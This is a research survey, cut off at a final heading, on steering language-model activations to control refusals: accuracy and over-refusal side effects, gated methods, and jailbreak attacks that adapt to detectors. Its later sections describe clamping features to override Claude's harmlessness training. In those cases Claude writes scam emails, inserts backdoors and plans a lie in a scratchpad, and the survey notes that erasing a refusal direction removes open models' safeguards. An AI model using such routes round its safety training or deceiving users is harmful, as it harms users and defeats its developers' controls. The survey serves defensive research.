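When O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini with a philosophy feature from the same search, accuracy could fall even further than it did with the refusal feature. The model also invented facts, such as that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The comparison is reasonably fair because all the directions in this SAE have length one, so equal clamps push activations about equally far. This is only one feature, but it suggests that the damage comes from steering itself rather than from a trade-off between safety and ability.

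Clamping the wrong feature can make a model less safe. In the trial of the 52 candidate features, the philosophy feature cut refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 34% and raised refusals of safe ones from 6% to 30%, so the model refused both at nearly the same rate. With 39 of the candidates, the model refused fewer unsafe prompts than it did without steering, though often by only one or two percentage points.

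The damage comes from clamping the refusal feature rather than from the SAE's imperfect reconstructions. When O'Brien and colleagues ran Phi-3 Mini on the reconstructions without clamping anything, MMLU accuracy fell only to 66.46%, and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly.

### Milder features and weaker clamps

Feature 22373 had the strongest effect on refusals, but another candidate, feature 20528, better balanced safety and performance. Clamping it at 12 raised the refusal rate to 79.10% for unsafe prompts and 19.47% for safe ones. The gap of about 60 points was wider than the unsteered model's. GSM8K accuracy fell only to 76.88%, although MMLU accuracy still dropped by 11 points.

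With both features clamped at 12, the model refused 98.81% of unsafe prompts but also 90.26% of safe ones. It scored 8.34% on GSM8K and did no better than guessing on MMLU. Refusal depends on several features, so clamping more than one may make sense, but each clamp then has to be weaker.

O'Brien and colleagues got much better results when they clamped both features at between 4 and 6. They tested these settings on prompts containing text that a computer had optimised to prevent refusal. The attacks succeeded 53.75% of the time on the unsteered model, 13% with the clamps at 4 and 3.25% with them at 6. MMLU accuracy was 65.79% with the clamps at 4 and 61.67% with them at 6, and GSM8K accuracy hardly changed. However, the comparison doesn't include over-refusal, and the attack text had been optimised against models without the clamps.

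Weak clamps did little against attacks in which another language model kept rewriting the request in ordinary language. These attacks succeeded 91% of the time without steering and 82% with feature 22373 clamped at 6. The rate fell to 10% only with the clamp at 12, where accuracy collapses. So the setting that does little harm to accuracy seems to protect mainly against attacks that use optimised strings. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these strings work by suppressing refusal, which would explain why holding refusal features on counters them so well.

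A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed a similar trade-off. Clamping a refusal feature at 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 59.81% to 79.97%, but it also raised refusals of safe Wild Guard prompts from 3.07% to 11.85%. Accuracy fell from 67.95% to 59.09% on MMLU and from 78.85% to 60.65% on GSM8K, a maths benchmark. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts reportedly rose from 8% to 60.65%, but the second figure exactly matches the GSM8K accuracy and may be a copying error. The other results show the trade-off even if that figure is wrong.

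### Steering a larger model

At about the same time, Anthropic tested feature steering on a much bigger model, though not for refusal. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, taken from the SAE with 34 million features. The researchers steered with each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. Steering between −5 and 5 reduced accuracy relatively little. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. The researchers were surprised that this range was the same for all 29 features.

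Within this "sweet spot", turning up a feature for multiple perspectives and balance lowered the age bias score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, by 17% and kept accuracy steady. This result is more hopeful than the one for Phi-3 Mini's main refusal feature and resembles those for the two weak clamps. The steering strengths in the two studies are on different scales, so 5 in Claude can't be compared with 5 in Phi-3 Mini.

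Besides reducing accuracy, turning up a feature could change the model's answers in ways the feature's label didn't suggest. When the researchers raised a feature for gender bias awareness, which fires on discussions of gender bias, from −5 to 5, the gender bias score rose by 10%. The age bias score rose by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.

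Anthropic attributes this partly to how the researchers found the features. They chose features by the text that activates them, which may not match what the features do when turned up. O'Brien and colleagues chose their feature by its effect on refusals, which avoids the problem for refusal but not for behaviors they didn't measure. A refusal clamp that leaves MMLU accuracy intact could still shift a model's answers on politics or medicine, so a developer would have to test for that separately.

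The same study is limited because it used multiple-choice tests, estimated accuracy from ten noisy samples per question, and steered the model while it read the question as well as while it answered. In the study's small trial of prompting as an alternative, it controlled the answers about as well as steering did, with about as many side effects.

### Prompts, averages and neurons

*AxBench* (2025) made the comparison with other methods systematic. It is a benchmark for getting a model to work a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept, and these combine into

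score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A fluent reply that is full of baseball but only half answers the question scores 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. If it ignores the question, it scores 0.

On Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, prompting scored 0.894, difference in means 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. Stronger steering always made the models follow instructions less well, so the best strength is a compromise between bringing in the concept and following instructions.

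This is only indirect evidence about refusal. A refusal clamp is meant to stop the model following some instructions, so it would lower the score even when it worked as intended. But worse instruction-following on harmless requests is the same kind of side effect seen in Phi-3 Mini, and *AxBench* shows that it also occurs with other features.

SAE steering has since done better. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* tested SAEs with poorly labelled features. They relabelled features by checking which ones fire on Stack Exchange posts with a given tag, kept those that a separate score marked as likely to affect the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but prompting was still ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since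 developers train these models to follow prompts. That matters when judging SAEs as a scientific tool, but a developer choosing a safeguard has no reason to discount prompting's advantage.

Better labels probably would not have improved the Phi-3 Mini result, because O'Brien and colleagues tested their candidate features by clamping them and did not rely on labels. The milder feature and the weaker clamps suggest that tuning would have helped more.

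The newest alternative uses the model's MLP neurons and doesn't require an SAE. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, and an engineer can steer with that vector just as with a refusal direction.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this in open-weight models as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. The vectors steered about as well as those from trained methods, with no training and no labelled examples. (They also tested neurons as detectors of harmful text.)

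In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap later looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron may fire on several unrelated kinds of text, but it adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in only about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. These findings would have surprised many researchers a few years ago, when the usual view was that single neurons mix too many concepts to be useful.

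The practical benefit for refusal control is that a developer could look for candidates without training an SAE. But matching trained steering methods is a weak result if prompting works much better than they do. Steering with a neuron's vector also still adds it to the residual stream, where it affects every later layer, so there is no obvious reason why strong steering should do less damage.

### Predicting the side effects

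Features can differ as much as 22373 and 20528 do, and their descriptions are a poor way to predict which ones will cause problems. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread in May 2026 collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions, where only one feature in each group affected the model's answer to a given prompt. For example, three features all seemed to concern the colour blue, but only one changed the answer to a question about the colour of a sapphire.

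Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict trouble from statistics that are cheap to compute before any steering. The idea rests on an approximation. If an engineer adds a small amount α of a feature direction d, a later feature j changes by roughly

Δu_j ≈ α·(g_j·d)

where g_j is the rate at which feature j responds to each number in the activation. A direction that lines up with the g's of many later features will disturb many of them. So features in crowded parts of the dictionary, or ones that often fire together with others, ought to be messier to steer with.

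Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B, and measured each feature's stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature changes the model's next-word scores across contexts, measured as the average cosine similarity between the change in each context and the mean change. If a feature shifts two scores by (1, 0) in one context and (0, 1) in another, the mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the stability is about 0.71. Identical shifts would give 1. Collateral spread is the number of later features that the steering disturbs, relative to the size of its effect on the next-word scores.

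The statistics predicted both better than a feature's frequency or typical strength alone did. Choosing features by predicted cleanliness also worked on new text, but the benefit varied by model. In GPT-2 small, the chosen features were more stable and disturbed fewer other features. In Llama 3.1 8B, they disturbed fewer others but were not more stable. In Pythia 70M, only stability clearly improved, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit was partial. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so a developer would have to refit the predictor for each one.

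None of this work was about refusal, and Duan's pushes were small, with α = 1 at a single token. A clamp at 12 on every token is far outside the range where a small-change approximation is reliable. The method could shorten a list of candidate features, but the developer would still have to test the remaining ones at full strength.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more basic reason for testing at full strength. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths, so increasing the strength changed the behaviour instead of intensifying it. In a second experiment, two vectors each produced their own behaviour, but adding them together produced an unrelated third behaviour.

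Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that an ordinary refusal feature would do the same. Feature 22373 raised refusals steadily over the clamp values that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and adding feature 20528 raised them further. But the vectors show that a model can respond to a direction in ways that no test at a lower strength would reveal. A developer would therefore need to test each combination of features and strengths they intend to use as a safety control.

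Engineers could also try to design steering vectors that avoid these side effects. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) uses an SAE to measure how different steering vectors change a model's features, then uses those measurements to build vectors that raise a chosen feature while disturbing the others as little as possible. A refusal vector built this way might have smaller side effects than a clamp on feature 22373, which O'Brien and colleagues chose without trying to limit changes to other features.

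### Small models and early dictionaries

The exact size of the side effects in Phi-3 Mini is weak evidence of what would happen in a frontier model of 2026. The two models in which O'Brien and colleagues measured accuracy are small and date from 2024. Larger models have more dimensions in their residual streams, so their features may overlap less, and steering one may disturb the others less. O'Brien and colleagues also steered at an early layer, which they chose for how well the SAE reconstructed activations, not for how few side effects steering had. Clamping the feature at a later layer would leave fewer layers for the disturbance to spread through.

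O'Brien and colleagues also used a small dictionary, with only 24,576 features. They name this as a limitation, since a feature that appears to represent refusal may also represent other things that a larger dictionary would separate. But the dictionary's size is a weaker explanation for the side effects than it seems. Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had nearly 1,400 times as many features, and steering with them still had side effects that nobody had predicted. Duan compared dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B and found that choosing features by predicted cleanliness worked less consistently with the larger one.

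Choosing a better feature, layer and strength would probably reduce the loss of accuracy, perhaps by a lot. Over-refusal is harder to fix this way, because clamping the feature on every input pushes the model towards refusing harmless requests too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a classifier flags a prompt or is unsure about it.

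## Can the feature be turned up only when a request is harmful?

O'Brien and colleagues ran an initial trial of steering only when a classifier flags a prompt, which could avoid most of the drawbacks of constant steering. If a perfect classifier had turned the feature up only for harmful prompts, Phi-3 Mini would have refused 90.65% of Wild Guard's unsafe prompts and 6.03% of its safe ones, with no loss of accuracy.

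A perfect classifier would also make the clamp unnecessary, because the software could return a fixed refusal to every flagged prompt. Evaluations therefore need to compare conditional steering with a fixed refusal as well as with constant steering.

### A threshold on the model's own activations

The decision to steer doesn't require a separate classifier. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST that uses two vectors. One is a refusal vector v, and the other is a condition vector c, which points in the direction that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The software measures how closely an activation x lines up with c and adds v only if the result passes a threshold θ:

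s(x) = |x·c| / (‖x‖‖c‖)

x' = x + a·v if s(x) > θ, and x' = x otherwise

In the earlier toy example, harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). If c is (1, 0), the harmful average scores 0.95 and the harmless one 0.71, so a threshold of 0.8 would separate them. In practice, CAST also squashes the projection onto c before comparing, and in some layers harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones. Once a prompt meets the condition, the software steers the model for the rest of the reply.

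To find c, Lee and colleagues used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of ordinary instructions. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two sets. They tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless held-out prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model that rarely refuses, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3% and refusals of harmless prompts from 1.0% to only 2.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, which has its developer's safety training, refused 76.2% of the same harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones without steering.

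Developers can also combine conditions into rules, such as refusing a request if it is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. They can reverse the comparison so that a model refuses everything outside one subject, which could suit a health assistant. The reversal worked better for subjects that are distinct from the rest, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions.

The harmless prompts in these tests were everyday instructions, which are fairly easy to tell from requests to glorify suicide. CAST did much worse on another kind of harmless prompt, maths problems, when Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested it in *AlphaSteer*. Three models that normally solved 79 to 96% of the problems in GSM8K solved none with CAST switched on, and none in a harder set either. Sheng and colleagues think the threshold rule misclassified the maths problems as harmful. They were testing a rival to their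 own method, though, and a threshold tuned on more varied prompts might have avoided the failure.

### One decision per prompt

A trained probe can replace the similarity threshold as the gate. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) built this kind of gate for several models, most thoroughly for Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model. State-space models carry information forward in a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens with attention.

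Their probe scores each prompt once. If the score is above a threshold, the software adds a refusal direction throughout the reply, and otherwise the model runs unchanged. They decided against scoring every token because the probe also scores the tokens after a flagged prompt as harmful, so the software would keep adding the direction and push every reply towards refusal. The probe's own direction detected harm well but did not control refusal, so they steered with the difference in means.

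The gate cut the attack success rate from 22.0% to 6.0% on prompts containing text that a computer had optimised to make Falcon-Mamba comply. The test used only 100 prompts, so the true rate with the gate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. The gate also reduced the success rates of three families of ready-made attack, from 98.0% to 5.0%, from 87.0% to 16.5% and, for role play, from 81.5% to 30.0%.

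The same steering without the probe stopped just as many attacks, but the model refused 86.0% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. With the probe it refused 12.0%, the same as with no steering at all. This is an easy test, because Bosco and Srinivasan had trained the probe on prompts of that kind. On OR-Bench-hard, a harder set of harmless prompts, the probe wrongly fired on 21% of prompts, and refusals rose from 32.5% to 46.3%.

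Bosco and Srinivasan also compared steering with a fixed refusal, returning a standard message to every prompt flagged by the same probe. This stopped as many attacks as steering did and refused 47.5% of the OR-Bench-hard prompts, against 46.3% for steering. The steered model refused 94% of the harmless prompts that the probe had flagged by mistake, although it could still have answered them, which a fixed message doesn't allow. Bosco and Srinivasan accept that their gate adds no protection of its own, and present it mainly as evidence about where models represent refusal.

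Steering can even do worse than a fixed message. In some successful role-play attacks on Falcon-Mamba, the reply opened with a refusal and then complied. In Mistral 7B, a transformer, steering raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%.

Bosco and Srinivasan tested CAST on Falcon-Mamba using their own probe and a refusal direction taken from the residual stream. The judge model scored every attack as successful, but only about one reply in ten was coherent. Most of the rest was repetitive text that the judge had counted as compliance. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that engineers should compute the direction from a layer's output before it joins the residual stream. That may be good advice for Falcon-Mamba, but it is doubtful as a general rule, since Arditi and colleagues steered 13 transformers with directions taken from the residual stream.

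### A map that leaves harmless prompts alone

CAST and the Falcon-Mamba gate either steer at full strength or don't steer at all. *AlphaSteer* replaces the switch with a matrix Δ, which computes a different push for each activation:

x' = x + λ·Δx

Here λ sets the overall strength. Sheng and colleagues want Δx to be zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones. They build Δ as the product MP, where P removes whatever an activation has in common with harmless activations and M turns what is left into r.

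Suppose that in two dimensions all harmless activations lie on the line where both numbers are equal, such as (1, 1) and (2, 2). P keeps only the part of an activation that is perpendicular to this line:

P(a, b) = ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2)

This gives (0, 0) for any point on the line and (1, −1) for the harmful average at (3, 1). If M doubles the first number and drops the second, the whole map is

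Δ(a, b) = (a − b, 0)

The harmful average gets a push of (2, 0), which is the refusal direction r from the earlier toy example. A harmless activation on the line gets no push, however large λ is. The null space is the set of directions perpendicular to every harmless activation, and the null-space constraint requires Δ to act only on those directions.

The example also shows where the method can fail. A disguised harmful request at (2.2, 2) gets a push of (0.2, 0), a tenth of full strength, and one exactly on the line gets none. A harmless request of an unfamiliar kind at (2, 1) gets a push at half of full strength. *AlphaSteer* uses an activation's distance from the harmless ones in place of an explicit detector.

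If some harmless activations also lay along (1, 0), no direction in the plane would be perpendicular to all the harmless activations. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and ordinary prompts probably use almost all of them to some extent. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions that harmless activations use least as if they were unused, which makes the protection for harmless prompts approximate. They then fit M by least squares, with a penalty on large values, so that harmful prompts in the training set get a push close to r.

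*AlphaSteer* tested its method against seven published attacks on 100 harmful questions. The share of attacks that failed rose from 48% to 92% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 21% to 97% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 25% to 98% in Gemma 2 9B. Adding r to every prompt stopped nearly all attacks but ruined the models. In Gemma, this cut the average score on four tests of usefulness from 63.8 to 2.4, while *AlphaSteer* cut it only to 62.4. In Llama, the average was slightly higher with *AlphaSteer* than with no steering. The method did worst against attacks that write the request in a cipher, 37% of which still succeeded against Llama.

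These are the best results here for protecting harmless prompts without a separate gate, though Sheng and colleagues don't know whether they extend to larger models or to reasoning models. A later paper, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), reports better trade-offs than *AlphaSteer* in its own tests on three models. Its method multiplies the push at each token by a single number, so an engineer can see which tokens caused the steering. In those tests, *AlphaSteer* lost the most accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found only a small loss, so its side effects may depend a good deal on the set-up.

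### Suppressing the harmful answer as well

Raising refusal features may not be enough if other features are still pushing the model towards a harmful answer. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore suppresses those features too. For each prompt, the unsteered model first writes up to 32 tokens of a reply, which the user never sees. The method uses attribution to find the SAE features that most support this beginning. It then generates the real reply with those features set to zero throughout, and raises a fixed set of refusal features for the first few tokens. In Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the larger of the paper's two main models, it suppressed 12 features for each prompt and raised two for the first eight tokens.

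The two refusal features came from comparing activations on sample refusals with activations on ordinary and harmful answers. This excludes features that are active in every assistant reply.

Ding and colleagues also built a test set, GUISE, of 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, such as research for a screenplay. They paired each one with a harmless request that has a similar setting. The table shows results for the 300 disguised requests they kept for evaluation. Refusal-SAE and CorrSteer-A are their adaptations of earlier methods that steer with SAE features. REINS-Gate applies REINS only when the features active on the prompt resemble those active on known harmful prompts.

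| Method | Harmful answer | Refusal | Other safe reply | Collapsed output | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Refusal-SAE | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% | 48.0% |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7% | 23.7% | 12.3% | 20.3% | 46.3% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| REINS-Gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 8.3% | 2.3% | 49.9% |

Some of the apparent safety came from collapsed outputs, which were empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. Refusal-SAE cut harmful answers by 25 points without producing any more refusals. CorrSteer-A gave no harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, because all its outputs collapsed.

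The result for Refusal-SAE is weak evidence against clamping a refusal feature. Ding and colleagues attribute the method to O'Brien and colleagues, who raised a feature that produces refusals, but the version Ding and colleagues use suppresses features that are more active on harmful prompts.

Without a gate, REINS lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, by less than five points, but it did more damage on other measures. The score on MT-Bench, which grades written answers in a conversation, fell from 7.25 to 3.15, and refusals of the harmless partner prompts rose from 3.67% to 22.33%. With the gate, the MT-Bench score was 7.22 and the refusal rate was 4.67%, both close to normal.

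REINS-Gate detected harmful prompts very well, but its steering was weak. The gate opened on 99.3% of the harmful prompts, yet the model still gave harmful answers to 26.7%. A fixed refusal behind the same gate would have left about 2 of the 300 harmful requests unblocked, compared with about 80 under REINS-Gate. It would also have refused only 13 of the 300 harmless partner prompts.

Qwen3.5-4B-Base has not been fine-tuned for chat, so it may have had little refusal behaviour to strengthen. But REINS did worse on a small chat model, Gemma 3 1B, where harmful answers fell from 82.0% to 51.7%.

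### How often the gate is wrong

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when harmful requests are rare. As an illustration, suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a gate catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly fires on 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, the counts are:

| | Gate fires | Gate doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 harmless requests | 999 | 98,901 |

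If the model refuses whenever the gate fires, it refuses 999 harmless requests and misses 5 harmful ones. It refuses more than ten harmless requests for each harmful one. To bring that ratio down to one to one, the gate would have to fire on fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests.

This is still far better than the 40,000 or more that Phi-3 Mini would refuse with the clamp always at 10. But the error rate may be higher than 1%. REINS-Gate opened on 3.5% of the harmless prompts in its evaluation, which would mean about 3,500 mistakes here. A developer can reduce these by raising the threshold, but would then miss more harmful requests.

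Gentler steering would reduce the harm from each false alarm, since the model might still answer a harmless request after the gate fired. But the model would also answer more of the harmful requests that the gate caught, as REINS-Gate did, so the control can perform much worse than its detector. It can't perform better, because no strength of steering helps with the 5 requests that the gate missed, which go to the unsteered model.

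### Attackers who adapt to the detector

The count of 5 missed requests holds only if harmful requests resemble the ones used to measure the gate. An attacker who finds a wording that the detector misses can reuse and share it, and the gate could then miss nearly all harmful requests. Testing against attackers who know about the defence is therefore more informative than averaging over existing prompts.

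Most of the evidence for these methods doesn't come from such tests. Lee and colleagues' main results for CAST use plainly worded harmful requests. Sheng and colleagues later tried CAST against the seven published attacks, and it stopped 67 to 81% of them on average, depending on the model. The main evidence for *AlphaSteer* comes from the same attacks, all of which predate it. In the toy example, an attacker would try to move a harmful request towards the line of harmless activations, where the push disappears. Success against existing attacks is weak evidence of how hard that would be.

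GUISE is more demanding in one respect, because Ding and colleagues kept revising its prompts to get more harmful answers from Qwen3.5-4B-Base. But they tested those revisions on the unsteered model, so the results show how REINS handles well-disguised requests but not how it would handle requests written to get past REINS or its gate.

Bosco and Srinivasan tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker can optimise prompts against the detector but can't change it or the model. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector fired on all 100 prompts optimised against it, and 1.0% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 15.0% on the undefended model. The same kind of attack weakened a transformer's detector. In another test, optimising prompts against the complete system raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3%. Optimising against steering that was always on failed outright, so they attribute the rise to the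 detector.

Some detectors failed without any optimisation. The detector for another model, RWKV-6, fired on every request when it was stated plainly, but on none of the same requests when they were placed in a widely known role-play prompt. In both transformers, detectors trained only on plain prompts made the opposite mistake and fired on every harmless request placed inside a jailbreak template, because they had learned to recognise the template instead of the harm. Adding harmless requests in jailbreak templates to the training data fixed this in the transformers, but not in every model Bosco and Srinivasan tried.

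## Why can strong artificial activation override harmlessness training, and who could apply it?

Someone who can set a model's features directly can change how it responds to a harmful request without having to reword the request, as an attacker limited to prompts must. Templeton and colleagues showed this in May 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They found a feature that is active on the text of scam emails. Claude normally declines to write such an email, but it wrote one when they clamped this feature to a high value and made the same request. Anthropic wrote in a summary for general readers that strong enough activation "overcomes Claude's harmlessness training".

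The scam-email feature probably also helps Claude recognise scam emails and warn people about them, as Anthropic presumes. So a feature that helps a model detect something harmful can also make the model produce it when set to a high enough value.

It is risky to guess from a feature's label what clamping it will do. For example, a general harm feature contributed most to the word "cannot" when Claude refused a drug request, so at its natural strength the feature supports refusing. But we can't infer from attribution what Claude would write with the feature at many times its usual value. Claude might refuse more, or start writing about drugs and violence.

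Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times the highest value it had reached on ordinary text. Claude then alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it, including that it was biased and should be eliminated from the internet. The researchers found this unnerving and thought it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". A more mundane possible explanation is that a language model's output becomes part of its input, so each abusive sentence could trigger Claude's trained objections while the clamp kept pushing it towards more abuse. Nobody tested this explanation, but the self-criticism does suggest that harmlessness training still affected what Claude wrote, though too late to prevent the abuse.

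Other features had similar effects at lower strengths. Clamping a feature for unsafe code to five times its maximum made Claude write a program with an exploitable memory bug, which it didn't do without the clamp. A feature for backdoors made it add a hidden way into a program. With a feature for secrecy at five times its maximum, Claude used a scratchpad, where it reasoned before answering, to plan a lie to the user.

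Clamping could also correct a false answer. When a user asks Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it normally replies that it has, which is impossible because the word is still in the text it reads. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum activation just before the reply, and Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

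Clamping could also override plain facts, so harmlessness training does not seem unusually vulnerable to it. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped to ten times its maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for coding errors made Claude report an error in a program that had none. Clamping a feature for addition made it treat a function that did something else as one that added numbers.

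Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem as if they might be. They were not surprised that such features exist, since models already behave in these ways when they lack adequate safety training or are jailbroken. They selected the examples and gave no success rates. We therefore know that clamping can override Claude's training, but not how often it does so, or how many features someone would have to try before finding one that works.

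### A decision to decline, and an ability left in place

Harmlessness training mostly teaches a model when to decline, without removing the knowledge and skill it would need to comply. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, describe unsafe abilities in safety-trained models as suppressed rather than erased. Anthropic similarly said of the scam email that its researchers had added no capabilities to Claude and had only identified parts of the model involved in what it could already do.

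*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for this. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on the 3,668 questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models received each question in its original multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options. They refused some of the open-ended questions most of the time and others never. In multiple-choice form, they answered both groups of questions with about equal accuracy, so a refusal did not mean that the model lacked the answer.

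Clamping takes advantage of this by acting partway through the model. Templeton and colleagues changed the residual stream at Claude's middle layer, for every token of the input and output. Earlier layers may already have detected that the request is for a scam. The later layers, which turn the activations into words, receive that information together with a very large push towards scam emails. Clamping doesn't change the request, so it adds no suspicious wording for the model to detect.

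Harmlessness training also doesn't expose the later layers to activations this large, because it adjusts a model using activations that text produces. Five times a feature's maximum is beyond any value it reached in the text that Templeton and colleagues used to measure that maximum. They suspect that clamping needs such large values because a feature is normally active along with several related ones, while a clamp raises one feature alone. If so, part of the extra strength only makes up for the related features that the clamp does not raise.

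A simple sum shows how a strong push could outweigh a refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever its support for refusing is greater than its support for complying. On a request for a scam email, the refusal signal is 4 and the scam-email feature contributes 1.5 towards writing the email. The margin in favour of refusing is

4 − 1.5 = 2.5

and the model declines. If an engineer clamps the feature at five times its natural strength, the margin becomes

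4 − 5 × 1.5 = −3.5

and the model writes the email. The refusal signal is still 4. If these numbers were logits and there were only two possible openings for the reply, the probability of refusing would be 1/(1 + e^−margin), which falls from 92% to 3%. The change of behaviour comes at about 2.7 times the natural strength, where the two sides are equal.

This sum leaves out the feature's protective role. If the scam-email feature also helps the model detect harmful requests, raising it should increase the refusal signal too. Suppose the feature is set to s times its natural strength, the refusal signal is 2 + 2s up to a maximum of 6, and support for complying is 1.5s.

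| Feature strength (s) | Support for refusing | Support for complying | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

Now doubling the feature makes the model slightly more likely to refuse, but multiplying it by five makes it comply. The limit of 6 is made up, but in a real model the refusal signal could plausibly level off while the clamped value keeps rising. A developer who tested only the lower strength would conclude that the feature was a useful safeguard.

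### Why real models don't just add things up

Both versions of the sum assume that contributions add together and that each feature keeps the same meaning as it gets stronger. Hewitt identifies these assumptions as two parts of the linear representation hypothesis, "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling", terms from a July 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Hewitt's experiments in November 2026 found counterexamples to both. Adding two vectors produced an unrelated third behaviour, and one vector steered towards four different tasks at four strengths.

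So in the scam email example, we can't assume that activating the feature at five times its natural strength has five times its usual effect. At that strength, the activation might affect the later layers in an entirely different way.

Hewitt responds to the objection that his optimised vectors are artificial by saying he sees no reason to think SAE features or differences in means are more natural. He says that averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that optimised vectors tend to steer better. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that his counterexamples don't meet the definition.

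The challenge is fair, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly, at least in some contexts.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla examined what successful steering vectors contain. If a vector that makes a model talk about baseball contains the model's representation of baseball, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into features that include the one for baseball. Shukla tested vectors for 950 concepts, produced by four steering methods, at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance.

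Poor SAE feature labels may explain some of that failure. Many of the concepts came from *AxBench*, and Jørgensen and Hansen had argued that its SAE features were poorly labelled. If they are right, the "matching" feature may often have been the wrong one. But the recovery rate is so low that nearly all the labels would have to be wrong for this to be the only cause. A vector can evidently produce a behaviour without containing much of the SAE feature that supposedly represents it. So when clamping a feature overrides a refusal, the feature's label may be a poor guide to how the clamping worked.

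### Who can force a feature

Whether somebody can force a feature depends on their access to the model.

A user of a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's computers, can influence the model's activations only through the words in the prompt. Anthropic noted that its users cannot manipulate Claude's features as its researchers did. A customer therefore could not use the method behind the scam-email result as an attack. But Anthropic added that the hidden abilities it exposed are "exactly the sort of thing jailbreaks try to exploit".

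The developer controls the running model and can therefore clamp any feature at any value or remove a clamp. An employee or intruder with the same access could do this too. For a hosted model, keeping a refusal clamp in place depends partly on ordinary computer security.

Anyone who has the parameters of an open-weight model can clamp its features or retrain it on their own machine. But clamping adds little to what they can already do, because, as Anthropic pointed out, they have much simpler ways to remove the model's safeguards. One is to erase the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did in 13 open models. A feature that overrides harmlessness training is therefore mainly a concern for hosted models, where the developer could otherwise expect the training to stay in place.

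### Overriding refusal by accident

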